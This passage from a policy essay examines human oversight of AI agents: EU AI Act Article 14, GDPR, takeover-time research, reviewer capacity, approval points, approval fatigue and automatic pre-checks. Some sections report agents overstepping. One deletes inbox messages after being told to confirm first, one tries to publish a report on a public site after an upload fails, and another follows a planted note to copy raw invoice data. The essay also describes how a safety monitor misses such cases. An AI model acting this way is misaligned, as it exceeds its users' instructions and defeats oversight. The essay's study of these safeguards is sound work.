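General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the same agent could repair a server and screen job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company that later changes an agent's intended purpose so that the agent becomes high-risk takes on the provider's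 duties, including those under Article 14.

The Act's prohibitions still apply to agents outside the class, as do its transparency rules if the agents interact with people or generate content. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026), providers of agents also have obligations under EU data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. None of these rules gives the engineer at an ordinary company a right to more than ten seconds.

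### How well Article 14 fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act fits badly even for agents in the high-risk class. They argue that Article 14(4) "naively" assumes that an overseer can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. But agents may act at superhuman speed, hand work to other agents, and take irreversible actions.

The provider of an agent also depends on another company, the developer of the underlying model, for much of what an overseer would need to know. To help an engineer interpret the agent's diagnosis, the provider needs detailed information about the model, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not require model developers to disclose enough. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control as a risk that developers of the most advanced models must assess, but it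 contains little on specific ways to oversee an agent.

Article 14(1) still applies despite these real practical problems. If nobody can effectively oversee a certain high-risk agent, the natural conclusion from the article is that its provider may not sell it for that use. Authorities may not go that far, especially since Gardhouse and colleagues note that effective oversight can be expensive and can remove much of the reason for using an agent at all. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" give a reluctant authority grounds for not forbidding the sale.

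### The new timetable and the draft standard

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The European Parliament's text, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), is dated 16 June, and EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records the signature on 8 July. Companies using AI to rank job applicants in December 2026 therefore have a year before Articles 14 and 26 bind them.

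The amendment changed when Article 14 applies but not its wording. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which is nearly the opposite of objecting that it neglects operational judgment. The amendment does affect the scope, because it moves machinery to a different part of Annex I in favour of a sectoral approach (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). Oversight of AI in a factory robot, for example, will depend mainly on machinery law.

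Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into technical specifications. Once the European Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof, because authorities would have to show that the provider does not comply. The details of the standard for Article 14 may end up mattering more than the wording of the law.

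The standard on human oversight is still a draft, called prEN 18229-3. The British standards body's page, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for overseeing AI systems in any sector, primarily for organisations that put such systems on the market or into service. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a public table of contents with several headings that Article 14 has no equivalent for:

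- "Reaction timeframe", within a part on risk management
- "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention"
- "Overload and conflict"
- "Testing for automation bias", separate from a heading on awareness of it
- "Limitations on residual risk", in a part on measures that the deployer carries out

The draft also sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. For the electricity network, these might be a monthly review of repairs, an engineer who responds when the agent raises an alarm, and an engineer who watches all night. Only the last two could stop a deletion. For remote biometric identification, the draft has headings on the independence of reviewers and on technical means of preventing unreviewed identifications.

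This is the best evidence so far that EU law will eventually address time directly. But a heading such as "Reaction timeframe" could cover a fixed number of seconds or only an instruction for the provider to work out its own. The second is more likely, because Gardhouse and colleagues report that the technical standard on accuracy contains metrics and methods but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell. The heading on infeasible real-time intervention suggests that the drafters expect some systems to act too fast for anyone to intervene, but the clause could either restrict those systems or excuse them.

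DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The European Parliament's research service reported in its *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated on 21 October, that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had come out and the rest were still in development. The committee must address the comments on the draft and finalise the text, and the Commission must then review it before any provider can rely on it for a presumption of compliance.

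### Meaningful and token decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Organisations could avoid it if having an employee click to approve each decision counted as human involvement, so official guidelines require oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on how organisations can put this into practice, treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful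 human intervention.

The 2025 EDPS paper, which does not offer a legal interpretation, distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight, though people often use the words interchangeably. Oversight is meaningful when a person is actively involved in a way that improves decisions, not just as a formality. It is effective when the involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. A caseworker who attempts meaningful oversight by studying each file carefully might still miss most of the errors, so the review would have little effect.

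One of the paper's examples is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the tool's recommendation. When people rely this heavily on a system, the EDPS recommends that the organisation presume the decision is automated and set up effective oversight.

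Article 22 covers some decisions that Article 14 does not, because it applies whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. It could cover an agent that closes customers' accounts, if losing the account affects them seriously enough. It would rarely apply in the storage volume case, because deleting old logs is not a decision about a person.

### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm even when organisations obey them. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies on the use of algorithms by governments. The argument runs roughly as follows:

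1. The policies assume that people can effectively oversee algorithmic decisions.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies call for.
3. Requiring oversight therefore leaves the faults of an algorithm largely in place.
4. The requirement nevertheless makes the algorithm seem safe to adopt, because a person is supposedly checking it.
5. Oversight policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, and they allow vendors and government agencies to avoid accountability for the harm.

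The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is open to challenge. The radiologists in the study of medical scans were usually right when they overrode the AI tool, which suggests that trained people with time to look can catch errors. Failures such as Robodebt happened where management discouraged proper review. A defender of oversight could say that Green's evidence mainly counts against oversight under bad conditions. This is a fair reply, but it means the case for Article 14 holds only if the overseer can do the job under the deployer's actual conditions, which the article does not require anyone to demonstrate.

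The AI Act itself provides a different reply to the third and fourth premises. Article 9 puts design before other controls, and Article 14(2) directs human oversight particularly at the risks that remain. A provider that complies with both therefore cannot use an overseer to excuse a bad system.

The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect testing because they expect people to catch the errors. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers relied on oncologists to notice, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it confidently. The order of priorities in Article 9 would count against such a provider, but only if an authority reviewed the provider's own judgment that the residual risk was acceptable.

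Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification democratically, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. This process suits a welfare office better than a private company repairing its servers, but requiring evidence would be equally useful to both.

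Johann Laux also starts from distrust of overseers, but keeps them and designs institutions around their likely failings. The EDPS sets out Laux's six principles:

- Justification: organisations report in detail on why they need the system and what they expect from it.
- Periodic mandates: overseers serve limited terms or rotate, so that they don't grow too close to the provider or institution.
- Collective decisions: several people or bodies take part, which reduces the effect of one person's bias.
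- Limited competence: each body has a narrow oversight mandate, so that none monopolises decisions.
- Accountability in law: people can challenge institutions in court.
- Transparency: organisations disclose how oversight works, whether it is genuine or symbolic, and how it performed in tests.

Laux's principles answer Green's worry about accountability better than Article 14 does, because a company that had to publish its test results could not easily present a sleeping engineer as a safeguard. They help less with speed, because two engineers cannot confer in ten seconds and a court will hear the case long after the volume has been deleted. For a fast agent, most of the benefit would come from applying the first principle before anyone switches the agent on. If the company had to justify letting the agent delete storage, and had to test the engineer's response as part of that justification,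 it would learn before the agent deleted anything that the countdown is too short.

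## Whether a person has time to decide

Ten seconds is clearly too short for an engineer who is asleep. Most cases are less obvious, so an organisation needs a way to compare the time a person needs with the decision window, the time the system leaves for preventing an effect. A person can review an action before it takes effect only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time for the intervention to work ≤ decision window

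The first and last terms are easy to overlook. An alert that sits unread for four minutes uses up four minutes of the window, and a running system may not stop the moment someone presses the button.

### A loan, a network repair and a car

Suppose a bank's system recommends refusing a loan, and the bank posts the refusal letter two working days later. The case waits a day in a loan officer's queue, the officer spends half an hour on the file, and holding back the letter takes a minute. That leaves most of a day to spare. If the review needed more time, the bank could post the letter a day later, because it sets the deadline itself.

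Giving a person time to decide is much harder in the network repair. One night the hypothetical company's agent finds a failing router, announces that it will reroute traffic, and does so three seconds later. The engineer might need about eight minutes to stop it: two to wake up and log in, five to understand the fault, one to decide, and a few seconds to cancel the change. Even if a better dashboard cut the five minutes to two, the engineer would still be far too late. The company could make the agent wait, but its customers might be offline while the engineer read the logs, so a longer window does more harm to this company than to the bank.

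In a car with conditional automation (Level 3 on the industry's scale), the driver may read or watch a film until the car reaches a situation it cannot handle and alerts the driver to take over. Researchers call the time available to take over the "time budget". It depends mostly on the car's speed and on how far ahead the car detects the problem. At 100 km/h, a seven-second budget requires the car to detect an obstacle nearly 200 metres away. Whether seven seconds is enough depends on how quickly people can resume driving after they have stopped paying attention to it, which researchers have measured many times.

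### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the car's request, or from the hazard itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies provided 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition, and the mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds.

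The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. That standard deviation measures how much the conditions differed and doesn't directly measure how much drivers differed. In direct comparisons, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, while drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had a larger time budget. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and presumably saw no reason to hurry. So takeover time partly reflects how long people think they have, as well as how fast they can take over.

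Most of these studies used simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and compared the 2.72 seconds with a mean of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had recorded in real cars. Perhaps people testing a car on a public road are more alert than volunteers in a simulator. The review found no single takeover time that applies to every situation.

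An average is also the wrong figure for setting a time budget. Most drivers respond fairly quickly and a minority take much longer, so a budget that suits the average driver gives the slow ones too little time. In one experiment in the review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to start steering or braking, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds among drivers. Someone two standard deviations slower would need about eight seconds. The situation was not urgent, so some drivers could probably have responded faster.

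All these times end when the driver first acts, so they roughly cover noticing, understanding and deciding, but not the time the intervention takes to work. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides evidence on that remaining time from ordinary roads. Its data cover 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in cars with Level 2 assistance, where the driver is supposed to supervise throughout and often takes over without being asked.

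In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time left before a potential collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. The median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter lasted more than five seconds. The delay came partly from the driver's braking and partly from the physics of the two vehicles.

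Adding 2.1 seconds to Zhang's average gives nearly five seconds. The total is rough because the two figures come from different drivers, cars and situations, but it shows that the last term can be almost as large as the other three combined.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested a seven-second budget. In a simulator, 57 drivers each took control nine times at 100 km/h and had to change lanes to get around a crash. There were no collisions, but drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds. The researchers divided the budget into the takeover time and a buffer, the time left for the manoeuvre. Drivers with buffers of five to six seconds did best, and the study recommends adding a buffer of 6.35 seconds when the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less. For a driver with Zhang's average takeover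 time, the total budget would be about nine seconds, compared with the ten that Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers.

The evidence for the buffer is flawed because every driver had the same seven seconds, so a driver with a long buffer was one who had reacted quickly. The experiment cannot show how well a slow driver would have done with more time.

Reacting quickly isn't always a good sign either. In *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, Sekadakis and Yannis (2025) reviewed 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration and moderately more crashes. One likely explanation is that having little time makes people act both faster and worse.

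Sometimes the information a person needs disappears before the time to decide runs out. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) gave drivers eight seconds to avoid a stationary vehicle while two faster cars approached in the next lane. Three seconds after the request, the first car entered the driver's blind spot. A driver who looked in the mirror after four seconds still had four seconds left, but could no longer judge that car's position and speed. The researchers adapted the scenario from an earlier study in which 59% of participants had hit another vehicle.

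Some cars that nominally have a human ready to take over do not give that person a realistic amount of time to do so. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one car issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another did so 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the fastest average takeover time among Zhang's 520 conditions.

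### How many cases a person can review

A window of two days is no help to a loan officer with a thousand files. The work also has to fit into the time that the overseers have between them:

actions per hour × share sent for review × minutes per review ≤ overseers' available minutes per hour

Suppose a system takes 3,000 actions an hour and sends 4% of them to people, who need three minutes to review each one. That is 120 cases and 360 minutes of review every hour, enough to fully occupy six people. Nobody can review cases for every minute of a shift, so a more realistic load is 70%, or 42 minutes an hour, which would require nine people.

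If the organisation has only two reviewers, they can spend at most one minute on each case, even without breaks. If they spend three minutes on each, they finish 40 cases an hour while another 80 join the queue. They could keep up at that pace only if the organisation sent them no more than 1.3% of the system's actions, or just under 1% if they were to be busy 70% of the time.

Spare capacity also matters because cases do not arrive at regular intervals. In the standard queueing model for one reviewer, with random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by load ÷ (1 − load). If reviews average three minutes, the average wait is 7 minutes at a 70% load and 27 minutes at 90%. It grows without limit as the load approaches 100%. Larger teams have shorter queues, but these also lengthen steeply as the team nears full capacity.

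Nobody has noticed a case while it is still waiting in the queue, so too many cases, or a sudden burst of them, can use up the time available to decide, even if that time looked long enough for a single case. If a storage failure sets off twenty alerts at once and one engineer spends three minutes on each, the last alert waits 57 minutes.

Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim, or about 100 hours on 300,000 refusals. At three minutes each, the refusals would have taken 15,000 hours. The company could have worked this out before the first batch and known that its doctors would not be reading the claims.

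### Same risk class, different windows

Frameworks mostly classify risk by sector or use, and by the severity and likelihood of possible harm. Under the NIST core, organisations estimate the likelihood and magnitude of a system's impacts. The EU AI Act sorts systems into tiers mainly by their intended uses. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable over time, which is less plausible for an agent that adapts as it works.

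A system that scores people for credit and a safety component in an electricity network can both be high-risk under the Act. The bank can hold a refusal for days, but the safety component may have to disconnect a faulty line within tens of milliseconds, before anyone could see a warning. Putting both in the same class is reasonable because both can do serious harm. But the class also determines which oversight duties apply, and Article 14 has the same general wording for both. It requires oversight to match the risks, autonomy and context, so the provider has to notice that nobody can review the disconnection before it happens.

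Some frameworks already include two related factors: how autonomously a system acts and how easily people can correct or reverse its outcomes. Under Article 7 of the Act, the European Commission must consider both before it adds a use to the high-risk list. This affects which uses are on the list, but a company deploying a listed system does not have to consider these factors again for each action.

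Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) applies the same factors to individual agents in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). An agent's risk depends on, among other things, the scope and reversibility of its actions and its level of autonomy. The latest version adds the complexity of the system and the use of third-party products. The framework also describes four levels of human involvement, from a person approving every action to a person only observing, perhaps with an audit afterwards. The choice of level largely determines the share of actions in the volume condition. IMDA warns that continuous oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale", but an organisation still has to calculate whether it has reached that scale.

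Neither a system's level of autonomy nor the reversibility of its actions indicates whether a person has time to decide. A simple script with almost no autonomy may act in a millisecond, while a highly autonomous agent may plan for an hour before it does anything that matters. Reversibility describes what people can do after an action takes effect, and they may be slow to discover that something needs reversing. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, the bank may be able to recover it, but the agent could send two hundred more before anyone checks.

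### Recording time and volume

A better risk classification would record how long a person has to decide on each type of action, how many such actions there are and how reversible they are. It would classify each type separately because the time available can vary widely between the actions of a single agent. If there were too little time or too many actions for a person to review them, the organisation could not rely on live review as a safeguard.

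For the hypothetical company, with invented figures and one engineer on call who needs eight minutes for each review, the record might look like this:

| Action | Decision window | Busiest hour | Reversibility | May the company rely on live review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | None; the agent acts at once | 40 restarts | Service returns within a minute | No, fails on time and volume |
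| Reroute traffic | 3 seconds | 5 changes | Engineer can restore the old route | No, fails on time |
| Delete storage after a countdown | 10 seconds | 1 deletion | Only from a backup, if there is one | No, fails on time |
| Delete storage after 30 minutes' notice | 30 minutes | 1 deletion | Only from a backup, if there is one | Yes, if the engineer is free |

The company could reasonably accept the first "no", because a mistaken restart does little harm, but it should not accept the third. It could give longer notice, make the agent wait for consent, limit in advance what the agent may delete, or remove its ability to delete anything.

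This rule would stop the company from assuming, when it estimates residual risk, that an engineer reviewing changes will catch the bad ones. A provider that had assumed the engineer would catch nine out of ten wrong deletions would have to redo its estimate with the engineer catching none. The rule would still allow both the system and the review. An emergency brake shouldn't need a person to approve each use, and an engineer who sometimes catches a bad change is still worth having.

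Existing texts already include some of these entries. The template that Gaube and colleagues propose for documenting oversight includes the time available for reviewing outputs, and they intend their definition of oversight to cover both time-critical and slower decisions. The EDPS checklist and the draft European standard also touch on workload and reaction time. These texts lack a rule for using the numbers to determine whether an organisation may rely on a person.

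### Estimating the figures in advance

One objection is that organisations can't know these figures before they use a system. A new agent may take ten times as many actions as its designers expected. Review time varies from case to case, and the driving research shows how unreliable a single estimate can be. An organisation could also choose favourable figures in order to pass.

But many decisions do not need a precise estimate of how long a person takes. The engineer has too little time to judge the network repair whether the task takes four minutes or twelve, and the loan officer has enough whether the reading takes ten minutes or two hours. The organisation also sets several of the numbers, including the countdown, the share of actions it sends for review and the size of the team. It can measure others in a drill or a small trial, and IMDA already recommends rolling agents out gradually.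 Frameworks call for organisations to estimate the likelihood of harms that may never have happened, which is surely harder than measuring how long an engineer needs.

The objection is strongest near the limit, as with a seven-second takeover, where a different driver or a busier road can change whether there is enough time. There the organisation should use the slow end of the measured times instead of the average, and treat the condition as failed until a test shows otherwise. This will sometimes rule out review that would have worked. That seems acceptable, because an organisation that wrongly assumes there is enough time may not find out until someone is too late to stop something serious. Overly optimistic estimates are harder to prevent, and the best check is to compare the recorded times with how long overseers take once the system is running.

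## Approval points: which actions wait for a person

An approval point is a step in a workflow where the system must wait for a person's consent before acting. If the hypothetical company's agent cannot delete a storage volume until the engineer agrees, the ten-second countdown no longer matters. But the company must still decide which other actions should wait, what the engineer should see, and what happens if the engineer sleeps through the alert.

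The most detailed official advice on this comes from Singapore. IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework for AI agents in May 2026, after more than 60 companies had commented on the first version. It is guidance, and much of it consists of things that organisations "should consider". It has four areas:

- assessing an agent's risks and limiting them in advance, for example by restricting its tools
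- making people meaningfully accountable, which includes designing human oversight
- using technical controls, testing and monitoring
- giving the people who use agents the information and training they need

Approval points belong to the second area. The framework's four levels of human involvement determine how often an agent has to wait.

| IMDA's level | When the agent waits | On the night shift |
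|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action | The engineer approves each restart |
| Agent and human collaborate | At significant steps; the person can also pause the agent or take over at any time | The agent restarts services alone but waits before changing a setting |
| Agent operates, human approves | Only at critical steps or failures | The agent waits only before deleting storage |
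| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though people may audit its actions later | The engineer reads the log in the morning |

### From trigger to record

An approval starts with a trigger, a rule that makes the agent stop and ask. IMDA suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment
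- atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- user-defined triggers, such as any purchase above an amount the user has chosen

An organisation can list high-stakes and irreversible actions before it switches the agent on. Atypical behaviour is harder to define, because someone first has to establish what is normal for that agent.

The software around the agent needs to enforce these triggers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", and it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway. IMDA recommends system-level controls where possible, because an agent can bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. At the hypothetical company, the agent's account would get permission to delete a volume only when the engineer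 approved the deletion.

IMDA advises that the request the overseer then sees be short and clear instead of a long log, with useful data such as the action's risk or a confidence score. This is sensible, but a short request can leave out a fact the overseer needs to decide.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A malicious note in one document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

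The researchers tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged twelve requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
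| Also the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with related events linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of linking the events is less certain, because the 95% interval ran from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, surely far more than an engineer would meet at work, so the volunteers may have been unusually suspicious. Even so, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in the best version.

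On the night shift, a request to delete "volume 14 (old logs)" could look harmless even if the agent had moved customer records onto that volume an hour earlier. The engineer needs to see that move in a source other than the agent's own summary. Hossain and colleagues built a prototype that records what the agent did and never relies on the agent's account. In a separate test, it detected about 89% of the violations, so some would still never reach the engineer.

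The choice of answers given to the reviewer matters too. IMDA considers approve or reject enough for a simple action, but suggests letting people edit a plan before the agent carries it out and requiring a written justification for high-risk decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends separating the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach, because an agent may respond to a rejection by trying another route. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company's coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check stopped it. An engineer who refuses a deletion should therefore be able to say whether the refusal covers one volume or every deletion that night.

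IMDA advises denying an action by default when the supervisor is unreachable or when the agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. This is clearly the right default for deleting storage. But denial can also do harm, for example if the agent waits all night for permission to reroute traffic around a failing router. Denying the deletion still leaves the disk nearly full, so the agent needs a safe alternative, such as adding temporary storage.

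The last step is to keep a record. IMDA recommends complete audit trails from which nobody can delete an agent's failures, but gives less detail about recording the approval itself. A useful record would include what the engineer saw, their answer, how long they took to give it and the action that followed. Hossain and colleagues also tie each approval to the exact action reviewed and check again if its details change. Without that link, an engineer could approve the deletion of one volume and the agent could delete another.

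### Tencent's permission levels

IMDA's fullest example is CodeBuddy, a coding agent used by engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent. It can write, test and deploy code, and its default rules depend on the type of action.

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read files | No approval |
| Edit files | Approval, which lasts until the session ends |
| Run a command in the computer's shell | Approval, which is permanent for that project or command |
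| Fetch something from the web | Approval |
| Use an external tool | Rules to allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check on each newly connected tool server |

Users and organisations can adjust these levels for each project. An internal documentation site may justify looser rules for routine edits, while a project with access to live systems warrants stricter ones. CodeBuddy explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language. It can also ask for approval again when a command resembles one the engineer has already approved but looks riskier, such as a routine download with an extra instruction that writes an unexpected file.

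Oddly, permission to edit files expires with the session, but permission to run a shell command, which can do much more damage, may be permanent. If the hypothetical company's engineer permanently approved a command to clear a "logs" volume in March, the agent could still use that approval in June, when the volume might hold something else. The extra check would help only if it detected the danger. For irreversible actions, it would be safer for each approval to cover only one action.

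### Approval fatigue

People who receive many permission requests tend to stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. A high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the requests were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, which may mean that they read plans more carefully or just that a plan contains more to disagree with.

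Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence because the right answer was known. The testers did coding work without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

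Fatigue explains only part of this, because even the fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. They worked in a test environment and had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic published the result to support replacing these requests with an automatic check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read permission requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so actual habits are probably worse. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

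Some requests are also nearly impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user did not review each action before it went through, and in 31, the request did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

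Experience doesn't remove the problem. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years. They set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent while it worked. To get through the reviews, they used four shortcuts:

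- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did
- treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the output and summaries for signs of trouble
- trusting the agent when the subject was unfamiliar

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations to the workload. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made close monitoring less important. The sample is too small to show how common each shortcut is, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. But trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects would be especially dangerous when a network engineer has to approve a database repair.

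### More requests, less attention

Adding approval points means that more of an agent's actions reach a person, but each one is likely to get less attention. A simple way to express the trade-off is:

share of bad actions stopped = share that reach an approval point × share of those that the overseer refuses

Suppose the company makes every action wait for approval, and the engineer, after dozens of requests, refuses only 5% of the bad ones. Now suppose a short trigger list covers only 60% of the bad actions, but the engineer is fresh enough to refuse 17% of those. The engineer then stops about 10% of all bad actions, twice as many as before. With these refusal rates, any short list that covers more than about 30% of bad actions stops more of them than requiring approval for everything.

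The 5% and 17% come from Anthropic's testers, and an engineer protecting a real company should do better. But fewer requests don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. A second group saw only the actions that an automatic review passed on. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

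The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. But people who set rules blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far, while the group that judged every action blocked about 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected. Eighteen actions are probably too few for much fatigue to develop, so the study does not test the main benefit of asking less often. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment ended. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat an "ask" rule as a safeguard in itself, because the rule only postpones the decision.

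*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents often forced users to choose between frequent permission requests and automatic review that they could barely see into or control.

### Ways to ask less and learn more

The simplest remedy is to require approval for fewer, better-chosen actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they checked more carefully when a request was to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests, so people may have attention left for the requests that need it. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, scored each type of IT ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. Its agent handles the 60% of tickets that are low-risk, such as password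 resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, an engineer approves the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A short list of actions that need approval may leave out a harmful one.

Reviewing actions in batches reduces interruptions, but it suits only actions whose mistakes people can correct later. Dayos audits a sample of its automated tickets every two weeks. Batch review works less well for a single long task. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to one confirmation at the end, and people who found errors only at the end did not know which step to check. Cigna's doctors refused claims in batches, so an organisation should make sure someone has time to read the cases in each batch.

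Automatic pre-checks let a second system approve routine actions and stop dangerous ones. Anthropic launched its version, auto mode, in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and began making it the default for many users in August. Auto mode works roughly as follows:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead, as do edits inside the project.
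2. A model quickly checks most other actions and flags anything suspicious.
3. The model reasons more carefully about the flagged actions and blocks those it still considers dangerous.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. If there is no way to ask a person, the software stops the agent.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In the cases it missed, auto mode usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake. Auto mode seems to do much better than an inattentive person, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. The night-shift agent makes such changes, so a pre-check could reduce its routine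 approval requests but should not replace the engineer's decision on a deletion.

Another remedy is to ask for the overseer's view before showing the agent's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The company could show the engineer the fault record and the contents of the volume, ask what they would do, and then reveal the agent's diagnosis. The engineer would still know that the agent wanted to delete something, so the judgment would not be fully independent. This process would also take longer, so it would suit only a few requests each night.

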